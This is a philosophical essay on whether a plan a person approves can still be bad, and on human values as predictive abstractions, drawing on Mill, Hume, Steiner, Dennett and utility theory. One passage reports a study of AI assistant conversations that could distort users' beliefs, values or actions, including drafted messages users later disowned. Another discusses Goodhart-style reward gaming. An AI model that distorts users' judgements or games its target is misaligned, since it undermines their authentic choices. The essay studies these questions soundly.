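# Human values as abstractions, and what could make an approved plan good or bad

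## Can a plan that a person approves of still be bad?

People often judge someone else's choice to be bad even though that person is content with it. Philosophers study these judgements in work on well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it), paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) and metaethics (the study of what, if anything, could make a value judgement correct). The judgements also matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, because somebody has to decide what a system that plans for people should aim at. They are harder to defend if human values are abstractions, meaning simplified descriptions that people find useful, because then there is no list of values inside a person to check a choice against.

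Suppose Ana, who is 41, works as an accountant in a city. An adviser proposes that she sell her flat, return to the village where she grew up, open a bakery and live with her ailing father. The adviser tells her everything important about the plan, including how tiring the work will be, and every prediction in it is correct. Ana understands the plan and approves it.

Some other facts about her favor going back to the village, and others favor staying. She has turned down shorter hours for fifteen years, as well as easy chances to visit home. She enjoys baking and finds nursing exhausting. When she is calm, she thinks that caring for her father matters most. The village would praise her for coming back, but her colleagues would call it a waste. In five years she would be glad she went, partly because village life would have changed her.

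To say whether Ana is making a mistake, we need to define four terms. A plan is a course of action together with the results it would bring about. Approval, or present approval where the time matters, is a person's current favourable judgement of a plan under the description they have of it. A standard is a rule or measure for judging a plan good or bad. A standpoint is the person, state or group whose attitudes supply a standard, so Ana today, Ana in five years and the village are all standpoints. One standpoint can supply several standards. For example, the villagers might judge the plan by its effect on Ana's father or on the bread.

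### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about value

Approved plans most often turn out badly because of a factual mistake, which here means approving a plan because of a false belief about what it will bring about. John Stuart Mill gives the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. The bystander can judge the crossing to be bad by the man's own desire, without a theory of the good life.

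If the adviser had told Ana that the village had no baker when one had opened there last spring, her case would contain a factual mistake. She would presumably drop or change the plan when she found out. People tend to respond to factual corrections based on what they already want.

A person would make an evaluative mistake, if such mistakes are possible, by approving a bad plan whose results they correctly foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) compares two men who try to jump out of a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground. The other believes it is important to be spontaneous, and may know that he will fall. Weak paternalists would restrain only the first man, because they allow interference with mistakes about facts but not with mistakes about values. Strong paternalists think that people's ends can also be mistaken or irrational, and that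 others may sometimes interfere for that reason too.

Ana has no false beliefs in this case, so if she is making a mistake, it must be an evaluative one. David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, gives the best-known reason for doubting that evaluative mistakes exist. He argues that truth and falsehood belong to ideas that represent something and can fail to match it. A passion, which for Hume includes desires as well as emotions, represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to something beyond itself than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall does. So he thinks a passion can conflict with reason only through a judgement that comes with it, either because the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist or because the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, only the judgement is unreasonable.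 In his example, he wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and he stops wanting it once he is convinced that it doesn't.

Ana makes neither of the two mistakes Hume describes. Her plan doesn't rest on a false belief, and selling the flat and moving home are adequate means to what she wants, so she doesn't seem to have got anything wrong.

Hume's argument, though, is only about what reason can condemn. Later in the same section he remarks that people often knowingly act against their interest, so he has some notion of an informed choice that is still bad for the chooser. He denies only that such a choice is contrary to reason. His argument doesn't address whether something else could count against it, such as the person's other desires or the feelings of other people.

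Many people have the intuition that some clear-sighted choices are bad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes several cases that prompt it. In one, a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. In another, a young monk who has trained since early childhood can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener, and he stays with no conception of those other lives. In a third, made famous by John Rawls, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

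Of these cases, only the grass-counter clearly tests whether an approved plan can be bad. The boy's wish to fire would probably fade, and his other desires would then count against firing. The monk knows too little about the alternatives, so his case is similar to that of the man on the bridge. People's intuitions about the grass-counter differ. According to the entry, some readers will probably hold that if she really is informed and has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her.

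Some philosophers would go further and say that no case of this kind shows that what is good for a person can differ from what they desire. In *The problem of defective desires*, Chris Heathwood (2005) defends the theory that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the desires they actually have. He considers desires that critics say are bad to satisfy, including ill-informed, irrational, base and pointless ones, and argues that each either is not defective or is defective in a way the theory can allow. Such a theory might allow for some defects because satisfying one strong desire can frustrate many others. If Heathwood is right, the grass-counter's critics have either misjudged her or found a conflict among her own desires.

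Anyone who still thinks that Ana is mistaken needs to say by what standard. Nir Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, builds his account around the need for such a "standard of correctness" and gives two medical cases. In one, a physician gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it on religious grounds, because the patient's values are wrong by the standards of the surrounding society. In the other, Mr. R., aged 42, is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. He has full capacity to decide and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by, and that the doctors should therefore refuse.

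The physician's standard comes from outside the patient's point of view, while the intern's comes from inside Mr. R.'s, provided that his point of view includes more than his judgements of the moment. Ben-Moshe extends a person's point of view to include a "true self", made up of the stable judgements that are most deeply the person's own, and an "ideal self", the same person with more coherence or a fuller imaginative grasp of the options. Evidence about the true self usually lies in the past, and evidence about the ideal self usually lies in the future.

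According to Ben-Moshe, interference on internal grounds is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. That seems right, but the justification then depends largely on knowing what the person really values, and he grants that nobody can know this for certain in a case like Mr. R.'s. What Mr. R. said before the accident might show his deepest commitments, but it might also show that he had no idea what paralysis was like. In Ana's case, the evidence includes both her fifteen years of staying away and her future gladness, and these may not support the same conclusion.

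### Good for Ana, good by her values, and good

The word "good" causes trouble of its own, because three different questions hide in "is this a good plan?"

A plan is good for Ana if it makes her life go better for her. Philosophers call this kind of value well-being, or prudential value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being distinguishes it from other kinds of goodness with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question.

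A plan is good by Ana's values if it serves the things she cares about, whether or not she benefits. Suppose the nursing wears her down so much that her life as a whole goes worse in the village. The plan would then be bad for her, but it could still be good by her values, because her father's care is one of the things she values.

A plan is good without qualification if it is good when everyone it affects is taken into account, not just good for one person or by that person's values. An accountant who loved only money and had a safe scheme for robbing his clients might have a plan that was good for him and good by his values, but few people would call it good without qualification.

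Not everyone accepts that these are three separate ideas. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate notion. He thought that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that it is good that I have it. The encyclopedia entry replies that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement we might want to make. Desire theories of well-being bring "good for Ana" close to "good by Ana's values". On these theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so if Ana wants her father cared for, his being cared for benefits her more or less by definition.

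The entry also raises an objection that goes back to Aristotle: we desire things because we think they are good, rather than thinking they are good because they would satisfy a desire. Ana's calm thought that caring for her father matters does not seem to be about her own wants. She takes herself to be responding to something, and a person who responds to something can respond badly. A follower of Hume would answer that the feeling of responding is part of the passion.

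The puzzle about Ana's plan is mostly whether it is good by her values, and whether "good without qualification" means anything more than good by somebody's values. Her well-being is also relevant, partly because she presumably cares how her own life goes.

Even if Ana's plan is bad, it doesn't follow that she must not carry it out or that anyone may stop her. A person can hold a demanding theory of what makes lives go well and also think that nobody may interfere with an adult's choices for her own good. The encyclopedia entry notes that, on some readings, Mill's position was close to this. Even in the bridge example, Mill thinks that if harm is possible but not certain, others should warn the man and leave the decision to him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

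### Five standards that might overrule present approval

If Ana's approval today does not settle the matter, something else has to supply the standard. Five candidates have serious support:

- Behaviour: a plan is good if it fits the preferences that a person's choices over the years imply.
- Liking: a plan is good if it brings the person things in which their brain takes pleasure, as distinct from things towards which they merely feel a pull.
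- Reflective endorsement: a plan is good if the person's approval survives, or would result from, better information and careful thought.
- The community: a plan is good if the people among whom the person lives or works judge it to be good.
- The future self: a plan is good if the person, having carried it out, will look back on it with favour.

Behaviour and liking are easy to confuse because ordinary speech uses "want" for both. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed, for some reason, to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. Someone may reach for the phone forty times a day without finding it at all appealing. Attraction is not quite the same as pleasure, but the distinction shows why a record of what a person does may be a poor guide to what they enjoy.

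### The same question about machines

AI researchers face this problem when they choose a target for a system that drafts budgets or recommends a career move. The obvious target is whatever the user prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant approach in the field as treating human values as preferences, inferring those preferences from people's choices or stated comparisons, and building systems to satisfy them. If Ana's adviser were such a system and her approval were its target, the plan would count as a success by definition, and no evaluative mistake could ever show up in the results.

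Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that target. They argue that people's preferences shift with time and context, and that people construct them from reasons and values that a ranking of outcomes does not capture. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards suited to the role of a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. This alternative does not remove the difficulty. If an assistant advised Ana against her wishes, it would be relying on a standard other than her preferences, and somebody would have to explain why that standard has authority over her.

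There is some evidence on how approval and other standards differ in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and they illustrate these three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest, even though she sees the forest accurately and had thought it important. Or it might draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

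Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

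These results are at most suggestive for a case like Ana's, because a thumbs-up rates a conversation, which is much weaker than approving a plan one has understood. Most of the figures also concern the potential for distortion rather than observed harm, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may partly reflect a robust human wish to defer. Their middle category, "inauthentic" value judgements, raises a harder problem because it compares a person's judgements with their real values. They describe those values as deeper guiding principles that each person must discover for themselves, which suggests that the values already exist. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, instead assumes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that humans are physical systems without a fixed set of preferences, and that anyone who wants to infer what a person prefers must first choose a model of that person.

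## What it means to call values abstractions

A complete physical description of Ana would cover every cell in her body and every signal between them, but it would not contain the word "want". The people who know her say that she wants her father cared for and believes the plan would achieve this, so she will probably go. These descriptions are at different levels, meaning that they use different vocabularies to describe the same system. Describing Ana's wants and beliefs leaves out nearly everything about her body, but it lets people guess what she will do, which nobody could do by following her neurons.

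Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on how an AI system might learn human values, treats all talk of a person's values as part of a simplified model like this. An observer models the person as an agent with goals and options to choose between. The model has to capture regularities that the observer can use, but it doesn't have to be the best one possible. Once the observer has chosen a model, the person's behaviour determines which values to attribute to them. An observer who starts from a different model may attribute different values to the same person on the same evidence.

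Steiner uses himself as an example, since he takes risks such as driving. If an observer assumes that he wants to survive, then driving is an irrational habit that he picked up from his culture and keeps because he has a poor feel for statistics. If the observer assumes that he judges the risk fairly well, then his goal must be more complicated than survival. Both descriptions fit what he does, and there is a formal proof that it is impossible to choose between such descriptions from behaviour alone.

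He compares values to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to its amount. An engineer can use the law without knowing where any molecule is. It predicts well within its range, though it isn't fundamental and fails for gases that are very dense or close to condensing. He treats "She prefers two bananas to one" as the same sort of regularity. Nobody has a complete theory of a person, but people still manage to predict and discuss one another's values.

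A story about dolphin trainers shows how small a useful model can be. The trainers wanted a clean pool, so they gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up so they could deliver it bit by bit. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what matters to people once people reward or optimise it. A listener needs a model with about three variables to see that something went wrong: how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering it, and whether they get fish. In that model, the trainers obviously want the pool clean. The listener doesn't need to know what else the trainers value, or anything about their brains.

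### How well a preference predicts

The trainers are easy to interpret. In harder cases, different models may attribute different preferences to a person, and Steiner proposes to compare these preferences by their competence. A person's preference for two bananas over one is competent if modelling them as an agent with that preference reliably predicts their actions across many contexts, especially ones they are likely to meet. A preference is less competent if the person's answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they hear the arguments, if similar people disagree with them, or if the preference doesn't help to explain anything else they want. A preference with enough of these faults is incompetent even if the person says they have it.

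Steiner suggests measuring a model's competence as the bits of predictive usefulness it provides over some period, minus the bits of its complexity. One bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. If a model gives probability p to an event that then happens, an observer using the model needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it, so better predictions make the record shorter.

Suppose someone chooses between one banana and two on 1,000 occasions and takes two on 900 of them. An observer with no idea what the person wants treats each choice as a coin toss and needs 1,000 bits to record them all. Another observer assumes the person prefers two bananas and chooses them 90% of the time. Recording each choice of two then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits, and each choice of one takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The whole record takes about 137 + 332 = 469 bits, 531 fewer than the first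 observer needs. If stating the preference takes 40 bits, the net saving is about 491 bits.

If the person takes two bananas only 520 times, the same calculation gives a saving of about 1 bit, which is 39 bits less than it takes to state the preference. For N choices of which a share p go the expected way, the saving is N(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)). If stating the preference takes 40 bits, about 617 of 1,000 choices must go the expected way to break even. Someone who takes two bananas 52% of the time would have to make about 35,000 choices before stating the preference saved bits overall. Whether a person has a competent preference therefore depends partly on how long the observer watches, as we would expect if the preference is a summary of data rather than an item inside the person.

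An observer doesn't score better on the measure by assuming that people want whatever they get. Steiner points out that someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can still have a competent preference for two, if that preference helps explain their reactions.

A rule can predict a person's choices well without describing a preference. If the plate with two bananas always stood on the left, "takes the left-hand plate" would save the same 531 bits without mentioning a want. Steiner therefore considers only agent-shaped models, which treat the person as pursuing goals, and he admits that he cannot fully define this set. He calls such steps "magic", meaning that they ought to be possible but he doesn't know how to do them. Another unspecified step is deciding which options a person has, given human limits. Some sequence of physically possible movements would presumably lead to a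 cure for cancer, and Steiner doesn't perform it. A model that counted those movements among his options would imply that he prefers cancer to continue. For now he leaves this step to common sense. An observer also has to translate between the vocabularies of different models to find out whether their preferences conflict, and how to do this is an open problem.

These gaps are serious because the banana calculation compares only the models that somebody has thought of and chosen to include, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

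### Why there are many values

Each value has a domain of validity, the range of situations in which it is a reliable guide. A preference for two bananas predicts what someone will take from a plate, but very little about whether they will change jobs. Steiner notes that "I like dancing" relies on a model in which a day consists of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. "I like tasting sugar" relies on a model of momentary sensations, such as touching sandpaper. Someone who ran Steiner's life entirely on the sugar model might have him stay at home and eat sugar continually, and it is obvious to him that he shouldn't.

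An observer can find the edge of a domain by building several models that agree in ordinary situations and seeing where they disagree. Steiner imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so an observer who treated the models as ten guesses at one true answer might well recommend the meal. Steiner thinks the disagreement is a reason to avoid the meal, because it shows that the meal lies outside the domain where anyone should trust the models.

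Values can also conflict within their domains. A taste for bacon and a desire to stay slim both help predict what the same person eats, but no breakfast fully satisfies both. If the person had a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, it would already determine how to trade bacon against slimness, leaving no conflict to resolve. Steiner expects conflicts because people can't represent the whole world in their minds, so they rely on simple rules that work well in practice but sometimes conflict.

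Steiner uses the term "one-sided competent preference" for a preference that fits the evidence so much better than its opposite that nobody would hesitate between them. The trainers have one, since an observer who assumed they wanted a pool full of small pieces of trash would predict their behavior far worse. In nearly all the easy cases of Goodhart's law, somebody violates such a preference. Ana's case is harder because a model in which she puts her work first predicts her fifteen years of turning down shorter hours, while a model in which she puts her father first predicts what she thinks when she is calm and her approval of the plan.

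Something isn't always acceptable just because people have no competent preference against it. An AI system might produce results that people have no competent preference against because they can't evaluate them well, yet something may still seem to have gone wrong. Steiner suspects that people in this position are objecting to how the system models them. That objection is a meta-preference, a preference about how others should infer one's preferences.

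If values form a collection like this, Goodhart's law needs restating. The usual version, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart, assumes that people have True Values, a single, complete and correct set to be discovered. In this version, a measure fails when optimising it leads away from True Values. In his Relative Goodhart, optimising for one model of a person's values fails when the results are bad according to other reasonable models, especially those that seem obvious when people discuss the case. An observer can inspect all of these models, unlike True Values, but somebody still has to decide which ones are reasonable.

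None of this proves that True Values don't exist, since one correct model of a person might exist and still be hard to find. Steiner's better argument is that nobody has said what would make one model correct when several predict about equally well. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that the number of abstractions may not be much of a problem. It focuses on "ideal values", the subset of human values that fully informed people would be happy for powerful systems to optimise for, and tentatively suggests that the most natural abstraction is a minimal core of these. That core may be a sensible target for a designer, but defining it requires a further standard, which is what fully informed people would be happy with.

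### Interpreting people from the outside

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone wanted to teach values to computers. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history and the causal connections among these facts. From this, we must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis thinks we need constraints to do this. One is a principle of charity, by which we attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have in his place. Another is a rationalisation principle, by which we look for beliefs and desires that make sense of his movements. For example, if Karl's arm goes up, he should have attitudes that made raising it rational.

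Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, concedes that he framed the problem of interpreting Karl too individualistically, because Karl is a member of a kind rather than a unique being. Steiner's measure partly reflects the same idea, since he counts disagreement with similar people against a preference.

Donald Davidson, who also worked on radical interpretation, thought that more than one interpretation would pass the test. As Piers Rawling explains, many, perhaps infinitely many, will satisfy the principle of charity and account for the person's behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

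Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) quotes Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same air without leading anyone to conclude that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks the comparison understates the problem, because the two scales never lead to different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every point, so their predictions sometimes differ. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

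If Ella does kill herself, Brown was right about something momentous. But he may have been wrong as often as Jones about other things, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster, and each of them can attribute his own failures to noise. If neither can find a pattern in his failures that would let him improve, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. He still thinks some interpretations are bad, such as one that insists Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

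### Whether abstractions are real

Even if Ana's values are abstractions, they may still be real, and a plan may still serve them or go against them. Dennett defends beliefs in a similar way. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. He doesn't think every abstraction deserves to be taken seriously. "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless.

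Dennett's test for a real pattern is compression. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the frame has little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The banana calculation is much the same test. The description "prefers two" passes if it fits 900 choices in 1,000 but fails if it fits only 520.

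A pattern can be real at one level of description and absent at another. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every cell perfectly, and at that level nothing moves. But people who watch the grid soon notice gliders, which are five-cell shapes that travel across it, and eaters, which destroy gliders.

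With enough of these parts, someone could in principle build a computer on the grid that plays chess. An observer who realised what it was could predict its behaviour by working out White's best move, without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine. Dennett thinks we accept a similar risk of error when we predict people, because it makes prediction much easier. We can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but we would have no hope of doing so by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

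Dennett also argues that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign will produce a particular belief more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. An experimenter could test this by varying the sign and counting the customers. Dennett thinks that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power. If he is right, Ana's concern for her father can help cause her move, even though "concern for her father" is a summary of many physical facts.

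Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, extends the idea to how people learn about the world. He argues that people extract real patterns from what they sense when they form and update internal models of their surroundings. On this account, everyone's mind constantly finds useful abstractions.

Values seem to me at least as real as patterns that pass these tests, but the tests are easy to pass.

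Most data contain many patterns, and James McAllister asks how anyone can tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Dennett's answer is partly practical. One person may bet successfully on a simple pattern with a lot of noise, while another bets successfully on a complicated pattern with less. Which pattern each chooses depends on how much effort they can spare and how dangerous mistakes are. Successful betting as a test excludes some patterns, such as those of astrology, since nobody has got rich by betting on them. But it may well count as real both a pattern in which Ana puts work first and one in which she puts her father first, so the reality of a pattern doesn't show that a plan should serve it.

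### Preferences as causes of choice

Some philosophers think preferences are more than patterns. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons. Behaviourism, by contrast, treats them as mere constructs that redescribe what people do. They argue that our best theories of economic decisions all include something that plays the role of a preference or a belief. In any normal science, people provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, so economists should accept that preferences exist. They add that being impossible to observe directly doesn't count against preferences, since the same is true of electrons.

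An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows the difference between the two views. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples can explain both choices. He might be following a norm of politeness, he might be seeking approval, or he might have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. If all these hypotheses predict the same choices, a strict behaviourist has to treat them as equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that the guest's thought processes and experiences would be different under each hypothesis, so an honest report from him or his behaviour in new situations could help to show which is correct.

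This kind of mentalism has much in common with the abstraction view. Dietrich and List accept that a theory may depict mental states in a simplified way, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet. They treat the mind as a higher-level notion than the brain and reject attempts to replace psychological explanations with neuroscience. They also see no reason why the best theory of a person must involve maximising a single function, so their argument gives no special support to a complete list of True Values. The main remaining disagreement is about cases where two explanations predict the same choices. Dietrich and List think one can still be correct and the other wrong, while Dennett thinks that sometimes neither is correct. Asking the dinner guest would probably settle whether he was being polite, but it is less clear that anything Ana could say would settle whether her work or her father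 "really" came first for the past fifteen years.

Mentalism also may not add much. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that no sharp line separates mentalist and behavioural approaches. If a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, then a hypothesis about mental states amounts to a hypothesis about how the person is disposed to respond to different inputs. Steiner was asking for something like a good summary of those dispositions.

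*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship-shard, which pushes the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

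Shard theory and Steiner's account both replace a single function with many context-dependent influences, but Pope and Turner ask how values form in a brain, while Steiner asks what an observer is doing when attributing them. He also expects far more overlap. People who divide a mind into competing parts usually imagine a couple of dozen mostly distinct parts, whereas he pictures something like ten thousand overlapping models, most of which don't bargain with one another.

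Even if shard theory is right, finding a person's shards wouldn't be enough to identify their values. Pope and Turner explain biases and quirks by the same process that produces friendship. For example, someone who once tested positive for COVID and had to isolate alone might acquire a narrow reluctance to take tests. That reluctance would be a shard too, but we would still have to decide whether to call it a value.

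A value may also have no single location in a person. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on what values are, describes a friendship as spread across habits of attention, memories and shared skills. If a person lost all of these and kept only a feeling of warmth on seeing the friend, the feeling might soon fade, with nothing to draw them back into the friendship. On this view, "she values her friend" is true because of the way many parts of her work together.

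### Prediction and importance

Ana could accept all of this and still object that a predictor's purposes are not hers. Steiner partly concedes this. Competence measures how useful a preference is for predicting a person, not how the person feels. People can care deeply about a value they are still unsure how to apply, and be perfectly consistent about trivia.

The banana calculation shows how large the gap can be. The preference for two bananas saved 531 bits. Ana's decision about the village will shape the rest of her life, but an observer who treats it as a coin toss needs only one bit to record it, so predicting it perfectly saves only one bit.

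Steiner replies that a preference can only be so important if it doesn't help predict the person. This is plausible, because things that matter to people usually affect more than one choice. They also affect what people say, regret and refuse to trade away. An observer who left Ana's father out of the model would have trouble explaining both what she thinks when she is calm and why she approved the plan. With a wide enough range of evidence, including her concern for him could easily improve the model's predictions enough to justify the 40 bits it adds. A model of her trade-offs could even capture one sense of importance by predicting how much she would give up for him.

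The reply is only a partial answer, though. The observer could give extra weight to predictions about momentous choices, but would first have to know which choices are momentous for Ana, and that is part of what the measure was supposed to reveal. The measure also has the opposite problem, because people disown some patterns that predict their behaviour well, such as addictions. A smoker's craving may predict more of his behaviour than his wish to quit does, but he would not take that as a reason to keep smoking.

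## Values in decision-making, bargaining and self-reflection

A smoker deciding whether to quit and an observer predicting his behaviour can list the smoker's values differently without either being mistaken, because they use the lists for different purposes. Other uses of values call for other lists. Someone who is bargaining needs to know which trades she would accept, and someone describing herself needs an account that she can recognise and live up to.

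### Values as reasons in a decision

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats valuing something as close to having a policy. People form intentions about single acts, such as seeing the dentist on Tuesday, and policies about kinds of acts, such as always wearing a seat belt. Bratman thinks they also form policies about their own reasoning. A man who wants revenge on a colleague might have a policy of giving that desire no weight when he decides how to treat her. He still feels the desire and may sometimes act on it, but revenge isn't one of his values in Bratman's sense.

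A policy can also settle a question that a person's judgement leaves open. Someone may think that medicine and music are both worth a lifetime's work and decide to organise her life around medicine. From then on, she gives a lot of weight to a chance to study surgery and little to a chance to join an orchestra, although she thinks as highly of music as before.

Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, argues that valuing something takes more than having a policy. He says a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, thinks those emotions are appropriate, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons in the relevant decisions. Someone who values a friendship is hurt when the friend forgets her, thinks the hurt makes sense, and sees the friend's illness as a reason to cancel a trip. Most people believe that many things are valuable, such as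 chess or Sanskrit poetry, without valuing them in this way.

Both accounts treat values as inputs to a decision. The sociologists Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, doubt that values explain much. They compare values to proverbs. One proverb warns against hesitating and another against leaping too soon, so anyone can find a proverb to fit whatever a person did, and the same is true of conflicting values. They prefer to speak of interests, meaning ties of concern between a person and particular things. Their objection is strong against an observer who picks a value to match each action after the event, but weaker against a policy adopted in advance, because the man who gives revenge no weight has ruled out some ways of deciding and can catch himself breaking his own rule.

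### Utility as a summary of choices

Economists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function. It is tempting to picture this as a quantity inside the person that drives her choices, but the standard argument for using one doesn't support the picture. The argument rests on representation theorems, which prove that if someone's preferences have a certain form, then some assignment of numbers fits them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as a famous example the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It covers preferences among gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it has four conditions:

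- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each option comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

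If she meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a man prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, and prefers the mountains to staying at home. We can set the utility of the sea at 1 and of home at 0, since the theorem holds for any choice of zero and unit. We then offer him a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that sends him to the sea with probability p and otherwise leaves him at home. If he is indifferent when p is 0.7, the mountains have a utility of 0.7, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

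The number comes from his preferences, so it would be circular to explain his indifference by saying the mountains are worth 0.7 to him. Dietrich and List may still be right that preferences are real causes of choice, but they need a separate argument for that claim, and the theorem would hold even if they were wrong.

A utility function also leaves out reasons. One man may prefer the mountains to staying at home because he loves climbing, and another because his brother lives there. If they make the same choices among these holidays and gambles, the same function describes both. It doesn't show that the second man would lose interest if his brother moved, unless we add that possibility to the list of outcomes. An economist can often predict hotel bookings without knowing such reasons, but people need them when deliberating about a holiday.

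### Options that a person has not ranked

Completeness is the condition people seem least likely to meet. Suppose a musician has offers from an orchestra and a school, and thinks neither job better than the other. The school then raises its salary offer slightly. If she had found the jobs exactly equal, the raise should make her prefer the school. But she may well find the improved offer better than the old one and still not better than the orchestra's. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and many conclude that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

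A model can represent this if it doesn't reduce the value of each option to a single number. Suppose the orchestra scores 9 for artistry and 4 for security, while the school scores 5 and 8. If the musician gives artistry a weight w and security a weight 1 − w, the orchestra is worth 4 + 5w and the school 8 − 3w, so the orchestra wins when w is above 0.5. But perhaps nothing about her determines w more precisely than a range from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the school leads by 6.8 to 6, and at 0.6 the orchestra leads by 7 to 6.2. If the raise lifts the school's security score to 8.1, the new offer beats the old one at every weight in the range, but still beats the orchestra at only some of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of this general kind, in which a utility can be a list of numbers or an interval.

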